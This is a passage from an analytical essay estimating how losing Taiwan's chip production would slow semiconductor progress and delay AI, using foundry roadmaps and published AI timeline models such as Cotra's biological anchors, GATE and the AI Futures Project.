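Samsung and Intel also have less experience with demanding customers. TSMC learns from the problems that Nvidia, Apple, AMD and many others find in their chips, and it has about 11 times the revenue of Samsung's foundry, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel has been trying to attract outside customers since 2021. The investment bank KeyBanc now lists orders for Intel's 18A process from Google, Apple, AMD, Nvidia and others, though its July list dropped Marvell, Micron and OpenAI without explanation. Centrum.cz's *KeyBanc* (2026) notes that none of the reported orders has yet led to a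 confirmed product. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, these customers would have few other places to go, so the lack of customer feedback would hurt most in the first few years.

Losing Taiwanese suppliers would probably follow a similar pattern. Samsung and Intel buy some of their materials and parts from the island, and finding replacements could delay both production and research. Once other suppliers could meet the demand, there would be no obvious reason for progress to remain slow.

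Weaker competition could have a more lasting effect. With TSMC gone, only two companies would have a leading-edge process, and each might feel less pressure to spend billions on the next one. The evidence for this is thin. Samsung has postponed its 1.4 nm process by two years even though TSMC is competing at full strength, so weak competition doesn't explain that delay.

A bigger danger of having only two companies is that both could fail at the same time. Intel's 10 nm process is the best example of one company failing. Intel had planned 10 nm chips for 2016, two years after its 14 nm process, but didn't ship them in large volumes until 2019. It had tried to increase density 2.7-fold in one step, without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The plan implied density growth of 64% a year, but Intel achieved 22%. On a logarithmic scale, its progress was 60% slower than planned for five years,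 even though it had its factories, its engineers and plenty of money throughout.

If every accelerator had depended on Intel at the time, the three-year delay would have set buyers back about nine months of progress in FLOP per dollar, assuming f is 25%. But buyers could get chips made by TSMC, and later Intel could too. After a loss of Taiwan, Samsung would be the only alternative to Intel.

Intel's record after 10 nm is mixed. *Intel заявила о самом быстром улучшении техпроцесса за 14 лет* (2026) reports that Intel cancelled its 20A process and had a difficult launch of 18A. Both processes were part of a 2021 plan to bring five to market in four years. According to Centrum.cz, the first 18A product went on sale in early 2026, about half a year after the deadline, and for months was available only in tiny quantities. That is still much better than a three-year delay. The trouble at 10 nm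 delayed Intel by several years, but its progress doesn't seem to have been slow ever since.

### Reasons to expect catch-up

Chipmakers rely on other companies for part of their process technology. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the EUV machines that print the finest patterns, and American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment. These companies would survive the loss of Taiwan. They would lose a large customer and the chance to improve their machines in its fabs, but they could take what they had learned there to Samsung and Intel.

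Samsung and Intel already have access to the newest tools. Samsung has installed a research version of ASML's next-generation High-NA EUV machine and is spending about 20 trillion won on a research complex in South Korea, Tom's Hardware reports. Intel plans to use High-NA machines for at least some versions of 14A, the process after 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* says Intel now works with equipment and materials suppliers earlier in development to fix defects before mass production.

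Followers also know that the next step is possible and roughly how to take it, which could make their research more productive. As a rough guide, Bloom and colleagues' equation implies that if technology grows by 35% a year, a company 2.5 years behind should find its research about 19% more productive. That advantage disappears as the company catches up. Samsung and Intel would also get little benefit where they are already near the leading edge, as with gate-all-around transistors.

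Spending would shift to the remaining chipmakers. According to Tom's Hardware, a modern process pays for itself only after a company has made hundreds of millions of chips, far more than Intel sells. Orders from TSMC's former customers could bring Intel up to that volume. Samsung's foundry has lost about 1 trillion won a quarter since 2022, according to The Korea Herald, and a surge in orders at high prices would greatly improve its finances.

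Governments would probably pay more too. Present subsidies are modest. The US government, for example, has promised Samsung up to $4.7 billion towards a project in Taylor, Texas, that costs more than $37 billion. It cut the award from $6.4 billion when Samsung reduced its plans. Losing TSMC would give American officials much stronger reasons to offer larger subsidies.

But money doesn't quickly produce experienced engineers, as Intel's delay at 10 nm suggests. TSMC's rivals would catch up more easily if many of its engineers could leave Taiwan and join them, which would depend on how the island's production was lost.

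Intel has made encouraging claims about 14A. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* quotes Intel's finance chief as saying "we have not seen this performance since 22nm," a successful process from 2012. He meant how fast defects are falling, so 14A may still have many more of them than a mature process. Intel has also said that 14A will be "within 5%" of the performance of TSMC's A14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*, which could mean up to 5% better or worse.

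The same article reports that, among processors already on sale, Intel's fastest 18A chip reaches 5.1 GHz and the fastest chips on TSMC's N2 reach 4.8 to 5.0 GHz. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in design and power. For accelerators, clock speed also matters less than density and efficiency, and Intel's recent processes have generally been less dense than TSMC's.

### What the published roadmaps imply

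The remaining foundries' roadmaps indicate how fast they expect to improve. In July 2026 Intel confirmed that it would begin volume production of 14A in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*). Intel claims that 14A will be 1.3 times as dense as 18A. Samsung had promised a 1.4 nm process for 2027 but now expects it in 2029, about a year after TSMC's A14 (聯合新聞網, *三星晶圓代工技術藍圖調整確定1.4奈米2029年量產 將晚台積電一年*).

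| Step | Time between processes | Density | Power for the same work | Density growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 to A14 | About 2.5 years | 1.2× | 25–30% less | 8% |
| Intel 18A to 14A, on schedule | About 2.5 years | 1.3× | 25–35% less | 11% |
| Intel 18A to 14A, two years late | About 4.5 years | 1.3× | 25–35% less | 6% |
| Samsung SF2 to 1.4 nm | About 4 years | — | — | — |

If Intel kept to its schedule, process improvement wouldn't slow, and Intel would gain on where TSMC would have been. A two-year delay, like the one Samsung has just announced, would make Intel's pace about a fifth slower than TSMC's. If Samsung's 1.4 nm process is as large a step as TSMC's A14, Samsung's pace is almost 40% slower than TSMC's.

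The comparison with A14 is slightly misleading for AI accelerators, because TSMC is aiming A14 at smartphones first. TSMC's A16 process, due in 2027, puts the power wires on the back of the chip, which suits large processors that draw a lot of current. A16 is slightly denser than N2P and uses 15% to 20% less power for the same work. Its successor, A12, should follow in 2029. An accelerator designer might well move from A16 to A12 without using A14.

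Intel's 14A has its power wires on the back, as A16 and A12 do, so it could be a reasonable substitute for either. Samsung's 1.4 nm process won't have them and is meant for phones and other consumer products, so its delay to 2029 may matter little for AI. The 2 nm versions that Samsung is concentrating on are more relevant, including SF2Z, which will have power wires on the back and is due in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* reports that Samsung plans to use High-NA EUV for 1 nm and smaller processes from 2030, but this is weak evidence because the plan is distant and Samsung has had recent delays.

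A reasonable central estimate is that process growth would be about 25% slower than TSMC's would have been, at least for the first decade. This estimate allows for delays to Intel's and Samsung's current roadmaps. Growth in FLOP per dollar would then fall from 49% to about 45% a year, and buyers would be about 11 months behind after five years and 15 months behind after ten.

The uncertainty is large in both directions. The companies drew up these roadmaps while Taiwan's suppliers were still in business, but without the extra money they would receive if TSMC were gone. Unchanged growth is quite plausible. Process growth could halve, but probably only if Intel had another failure like 10 nm and Samsung also kept missing its dates. To catch up fully within ten years, the survivors would have to improve 25% faster than TSMC for the whole decade. The rate of improvement implied by Intel's published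 figures for 14A would be enough if Intel could sustain it for several more generations.

### Would the old rate have lasted anyway?

TSMC's density gains are getting smaller. Its 3 nm process was about 1.7 times as dense as its 5 nm process, while A14 will be 1.2 times as dense as N2. A13, due a year after A14, will add 6% to the density of logic circuits. Density is growing at 8% a year, less than a quarter of the long-run growth rate that Bloom and colleagues give for transistor counts.

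Power savings have held up better than density gains. TSMC claims a 25% to 30% saving for A14, in line with the 20% to 30% that foundries have typically claimed for a new node. Heat limits most large AI chips, so the slowdown may affect their designers less than one would expect from the density figures.

Some parts of a modern transistor are only a few dozen atoms thick, so transistors can't keep shrinking indefinitely. Epoch AI predicted in a 2022 study that shrinking them would stop improving GPUs sometime between 2027 and 2035. Such predictions have often been wrong, and Bloom and colleagues note that there always seems to be talk of Moore's law slowing down.

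A forecaster has to separate this slowdown from the effects of losing Taiwan. In the formula for D(t), g_n is the process growth that would have happened without the loss, which may be lower than the past rate. If physical limits were about to halve process growth everywhere, comparing growth after the loss with the historical trend would add about six weeks to the estimated damage every year, even though TSMC would have slowed just as much without the loss.

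If all foundries eventually reach the same physical limit, even the initial drop won't be permanent. Suppose TSMC would have reached that limit in 2036, and its rivals are 2.5 years behind in 2028. The rivals would have 10.5 years of progress left to make at TSMC's pace. At a 25% slower pace, that would take 14 years, so they would reach the limit in 2042. The part of the drop that comes from using an older process would then be gone.

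## How AI timeline models can represent the loss

Losing seven or eight months of progress in FLOP per dollar wouldn't delay advanced AI by the same amount, because AI companies could spend more on chips and their algorithms would keep improving. Several published models use the computing power available for training to forecast when AI will reach some level of ability. Users can estimate the delay with these models if they apply the loss to the right parameter.

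### Where FLOP per dollar enters

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast called biological anchors. It estimates how many operations it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford them. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, that date depends on hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and how much the largest buyers will spend. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model also combines investment with price-performance to estimate how many operations are available each year.

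Cotra's model has separate inputs for a level drop and a slope change. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her figures with those from a forecasting tournament, lists these inputs as FLOP per dollar in 2025 and the halving time of compute prices. Her defaults are 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and 2.5 years. A level drop with k = 1.3 lowers the starting value to about 3.1 × 10¹⁷. If process growth also slowed by a quarter, the halving time would rise to about 2.7 years.

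Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the decline in hardware costs among the model's parameters. Davidson estimated from GPU data that hardware efficiency eventually grows about 5.2 times as fast as research input, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). That is close to the factor of 5 implied by Bloom and colleagues' estimate. A user could represent a one-time drop in computing power per dollar by lowering hardware efficiency at the date of the loss, and slower growth afterward by making hardware research less productive.

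*GATE* is itself a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, and it gives the equation for hardware in full:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta\,H^{-\phi} R^{\lambda} \times \frac{\ln H_{\max} - \ln H}{\ln H_{\max} - \ln H_0}$$

H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware performs in a year, and R is yearly spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets how productive that research is, φ sets how quickly further gains get harder, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending. H starts at 10¹⁸, roughly the value for an Nvidia H100. The final fraction slows growth to zero as H approaches a ceiling of 10²³, which comes from an estimate of the minimum energy conventional chips could use per operation.

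To represent a level drop, the user divides H by k at the date of the loss. *GATE* starts with H doubling every 2.5 years, so a 1.3-fold drop erases about 11 months of hardware progress. The drop would then shrink over time, because a lower H makes further gains easier and leaves more room below the ceiling. With the default values and constant research spending, about half the drop would remain after 15 years.

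A change in slope should be modeled as a change in θ. Slowing process growth by a quarter would slow hardware growth by about 6%, which means lowering θ from 0.192 to 0.18. Cutting research spending, R, instead would have little effect. *GATE* puts world spending on hardware research at very roughly $100 billion a year and TSMC's at $5.5 billion in 2022. Because λ is only 0.14, removing TSMC's share would slow hardware growth by less than 1%, and even halving all research spending would slow it by only 9%. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, halving research spending would initially halve growth. The ceiling should stay the same because losing Taiwan wouldn't change the physical limits on hardware.

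In *GATE*, better hardware affects only newly bought chips, while the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year. A drop in the level of computing power per dollar would therefore lower total computing power gradually. If the stock had been tripling every year and purchases continued as before, half the drop would show up in the total after six months and three quarters after a year.

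The default range for the starting value of H, 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹, spans a factor of 100, which is far larger than any plausible k. To see the effect of the loss, a user therefore has to run the model twice, once with the loss and once without it, and keep every other input the same.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, released its current model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares that model with Cotra's, Davidson's and Epoch's. The simplest place to enter the loss of Taiwan's processes is the forecast of how much computing power AI companies will have, which the project has previously published separately.

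None of these four models appears to include a scenario for losing Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention a possible conflict. In AI 2027, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan, but only in response to America's lead in computing power. According to the same post, a war could easily start for other reasons, before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

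| Model | Where a level drop goes | Where a slope change goes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | FLOP per dollar at the start | Halving time of compute prices |
| Davidson (2023) | Hardware efficiency at the loss | Productivity of hardware research |
| *GATE* | H at the loss | θ |
| AI Futures Project | Forecast level of compute | Forecast growth of compute |

### The delay to a given amount of training

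Suppose an AI system needs a fixed number of operations to train. The operations a developer can afford, C, are its spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. If C grows at a logarithmic rate r, a level drop of k gives:

$$\ln C_{\text{new}}(t) = \ln C_{\text{old}}(t) - \ln k$$

To return to the level it would have had, C must grow by a factor of k, which takes

$$\Delta = \frac{\ln k}{r}$$

years. The formula for years of hardware progress lost has the same numerator, but divides by g, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar alone. As long as spending is rising, r is larger than g and the delay is shorter than the years lost.

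Training compute for leading models grew up to fivefold a year until the mid-2020s. At that rate, k = 1.5 causes a delay of ln 1.5 / ln 5 years, or about three months. With flat spending, all growth has to come from cheaper computing, so the delay equals the full one to one and a half years of lost hardware progress. The flat-spending row below assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

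| Growth in training compute | k = 1.3 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 times a year | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2.2 times a year | 4 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1.49 times a year (flat spending) | 8 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 1.25 times a year | 14 months | 22 months | 37 months |

The upper rows describe recent years best. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and might grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027. But Epoch AI argues that scaling will slow because new data centres and chip factories take years to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the AI Futures Project's work, projects that growth in global AI compute will fall from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031,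 mainly because of limits on EUV lithography.

The same drop in FLOP per dollar would therefore cause a longer delay in 2031 than in 2027. At 1.25 times a year, though, total compute would be growing more slowly than FLOP per dollar has been, which would probably mean that factories, rather than budgets, were limiting supply. In that case, a higher price per chip wouldn't reduce the number made, so k should include only the loss of performance per chip.

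In Cotra's model, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the economy's output. A 1.3-fold drop in computing power per dollar would delay a given run by five months before spending reaches that limit and by ten months afterward. Her median forecast for transformative AI was 2050, so neither delay would change that forecast much.

These delays assume that the developer doesn't change its spending. A developer that spent 30% more after a 1.3-fold drop in computing power per dollar would face no delay. That might be affordable for a single training run, but it would be expensive to keep up indefinitely. A recession caused by the same war could instead reduce spending.

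Algorithms also improve, so each year a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same ability. *GATE* cites studies in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If that requirement halved every year while training compute tripled, a 1.3-fold drop would delay a given ability by less than two months, whereas it would delay reaching a given number of operations by three months. The shorter estimate assumes algorithms would keep improving just as fast with less computing power for experiments.

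If process growth slowed as well, the gap would widen over time. Suppose the growth rate of FLOP per dollar falls by σ, and the developer would have reached its target T years after replacement chips arrived. The delay is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\ln k + \sigma T}{r - \sigma}$$

With the central estimates for both losses, σ is 0.025. If the target is five years away and compute triples each year, the delay rises from about three months to just over four.

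The formula needs to be applied carefully in models where AI speeds up its own development, because a drop in computing power also slows the research that would produce the later acceleration. The delay depends mainly on how fast progress was at the time of the drop, and faster growth later does little to shorten it.

For near-term AI forecasts, the wait for replacement chips matters more than how much worse those chips would be. After a loss at the end of 2026, the wait would last until 2028 or 2029. In its early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. If Kokotajlo is right, the worse chips would arrive too late to affect that date much,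 and almost all of the delay would come from the shortage.

### A forecast with slower growth in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. It measures ability by the 50% time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. This is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for AI research also grew exponentially.

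In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use computing power. With both trends roughly constant, the growth rate of the time horizon Y is proportional to the growth rate of compute C:

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if human researchers are included as a second input, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

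A test of one part of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for models that used their training compute inefficiently. But the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

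The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than the old trend suggests. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the flattening might indicate, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

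Whitfill and colleagues assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a modeler could represent the loss of Taiwan by changing that assumption. OpenAI's compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so a 1.3-fold drop in FLOP per dollar would make the time horizon about 1.3 times shorter than otherwise. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the delay would be under three months. In this model, having less compute for experiments also slows algorithmic progress, so the delay from a k-fold drop is ln k divided by the growth rate of compute.

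The delays in their forecast are much longer because slower growth keeps widening the gap. A slowdown in process technology alone would have a much smaller effect. With compute tripling every year, cutting growth in FLOP per dollar from 49% to 45% would slow the time horizon's growth by only about 2%.

The model assumes that computing power is the main limit on algorithmic progress, which rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone. More recent data may also cast doubt on its assumption of a constant trend. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the seven months in the model. Unless compute growth sped up just as much, something else contributed to the improvement.

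### A chance that war derails progress

A different approach is to estimate the probability that war will prevent AI from arriving by a certain date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary events, including new algorithms, cheap robots and a huge expansion of chip production, and estimates a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043. One of the ten events is avoiding derailment by war, which it estimates at 70%.

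The 70% comes from two judgements. They put the chance of severe war by 2042 at 40%, assuming the world is on course for this kind of AI, and the chance that such a war delays it past 2042 at 75%:

$$1 - 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.70$$

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied heavily on other forecasters for the chance of war. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. Extending that risk at a constant rate gives 36% over 15 years. One rather loose reading of polls of international relations experts gave 71%. Forecasts of a war between great powers ranged from 20% to 45% by the early 2040s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned lower, towards 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but then raised their overall estimate because a country close to developing such AI might provoke an attack.

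Their account of the damage is mostly about output. Fighting, sabotage, sanctions, missing materials or engineers' refusal to work could close TSMC's fabs. China might also redirect the fabs' output to its own market. Production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants, but this would take years because those fabs would have no free capacity and companies would need to adapt their designs and raise yields. Their account also has prices rising sharply as AI developers compete with Apple and other buyers for wafers.

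A derailment probability differs from a level drop or a slope change because it combines the chance of war, the length of the delay and the date when AI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a war delays AI by four years, and AI would otherwise have been equally likely to arrive at any time in the last eight years before the deadline. The chance of missing the deadline is then 50%. If AI would have arrived at least five years before the deadline, it would still arrive in time despite the same delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore say that readers who expect this AI within five or ten years should substantially lower the estimated risk. For a deadline of 2100, they raise their estimate of the chance of avoiding derailment by war to 90%.

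The war estimate does little to explain their low total. Removing it would raise the result from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

Their framework can better represent worse chips through another of its ten events, that running the AI will cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. They give this a 16% chance. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold within 15 years, and a 1.3-fold drop would remove about 6% of a 100-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale. Their main uncertainty is how much computing power the AI needs, and their range for it covers at least eight powers of ten, so the drop would lower the 16% by only about one percentage point. They think a severe war would have a 75% chance of derailing progress, so nearly all of that damage must come from something other than inferior chip technology.

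### The Samsung objection

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether losing TSMC would matter so much. The commenter had the impression that Samsung was only about one generation behind and Intel about two, and said that Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its GPUs. Nvidia did use Samsung for its GeForce cards, but not for its flagship data-centre GPU.

Sanders replied that they didn't consider TSMC indispensable, but that losing it would probably cause a delay of "a handful of years". The table sorts the causes of delay he gave.

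| Cause of delay | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Nvidia has to bid for Samsung's capacity | Capacity |
| Samsung has to get out of existing contracts | Capacity |
| Engineers adapt GPU designs to Samsung's process | Time for the transfer |
| Samsung makes masks and starts production | Time for the transfer |
| Samsung fixes early yield problems | Time for the transfer, or technology if yields stay low |
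| Companies build new fabs for TSMC's former customers | Capacity |
| Investors hesitate while the conflict continues | Capacity |

Of the problems in the reply, only persistently poor yields would belong in k, because nothing else there implies that a finished GPU from Samsung would be slower, less efficient or more expensive to make. The commenter could therefore be right that the technology gap is modest, while Sanders is right that replacing TSMC's output would take years.

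The reply also gave two examples of the capacity problem. In 2023, Nvidia probably couldn't have outbid Apple, which was earning about $10 billion in profit a month. By 2035, Nvidia might already dominate production at both TSMC and Samsung, leaving no other company's wafers to take over. In that case, much of the redesign work would already be done, but the lost output would be just as hard to replace.

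Intel's 18A process has improved its position since this exchange, and accelerator makers can compete for wafers more easily than in 2023. Sanders suggested that a delay of a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing AI past 2043. Replacing the essay's 75% with 50% would raise the chance of avoiding derailment from 70% to 80%, although the 75% also covers wars that do far more than close TSMC's fabs.

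### Cutting the number of chips

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, models the loss entirely as a cut in supply. It starts from AI 2027's figures for OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year. In its scenario, after an invasion in March or November 2026, the United States and China can use only chips made at home, which together amount to 10% or less of the former world market. The flow of new computing power to American AI companies falls by a factor of 12 to 18.

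In the post's simulation, OpenBrain's new supply then resumes growing at its old rate from this lower level, so a 12- to 18-fold cut leaves it 2.0 to 2.4 years behind its old path. A 1.3-fold technology drop at the same growth rate would set it back less than three months.

Total computing power is affected much less at first, because OpenBrain keeps the chips it already has. In one version, where progress is proportional to compute and the invasion comes in November 2026, OpenBrain needs 33 months from May 2025 to perform 10²⁹ operations, compared with about 28 months under the same settings without an invasion. If the American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which is likely according to the post, the cut affects it even less.

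The post probably overstates the cut, at least beyond the first year or two, because it leaves out Samsung's factories in South Korea and any faster growth as the surviving companies expand. But it also treats each remaining chip as equal to the chips that were lost, so a forecaster might reasonably add a technology drop.

### Counting the same loss twice

One way to combine k with a supply cut is to write the computing power that buyers get in a year as

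$$C = q \times \min\left(N,\ \frac{B}{p}\right)$$

Here q is the performance of each chip, N is the number of working chips that factories can make, B is total spending, and p is the price of a chip without scarcity. The level drop k is the factor by which q/p falls. During a shortage, N limits the number of chips sold, so a higher p doesn't change how much computing power buyers get. After factories have expanded, B/p is the limit, and the computing power that B buys falls by the full factor k.

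Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on accelerators at $40,000 each, which gives them 2.5 million chips. After the loss, factories can make only 500,000 a year, and each is 1.3 times slower. A year's chips then provide as much computing power as about 385,000 of the old ones, 6.5 times less than before. If buyers still spend $100 billion, they bid the price up to $200,000, and FLOP per dollar at market prices also falls 6.5-fold.

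A forecaster could get the right total by dividing the old total by 6.5, or by dividing the number of chips by 5 and each chip's performance by 1.3. A forecaster who used the market price and also cut the number of chips would get the equivalent of 77,000 old chips, a fifth of the right total.

Yield can also be counted twice. If Samsung's poor yield has already reduced the number of working chips in N, it shouldn't reduce supply again through k. Poor yield can still raise p, which matters after the shortage. Supply measured in H100 equivalents is already adjusted for slower chips, so forecasts that use that unit shouldn't adjust for them again.

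Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 75% also includes the wait for new capacity and the work of moving designs. A modeller who has already entered a shortage and a drop in the level of computing power per dollar should leave out the part of the 75% that comes from lost chip production, to avoid counting it twice. The model would then calculate how often the delay from lost production pushes AI past the deadline. A separate probability could cover other effects of war, such as destroyed data centres or the deaths of researchers.
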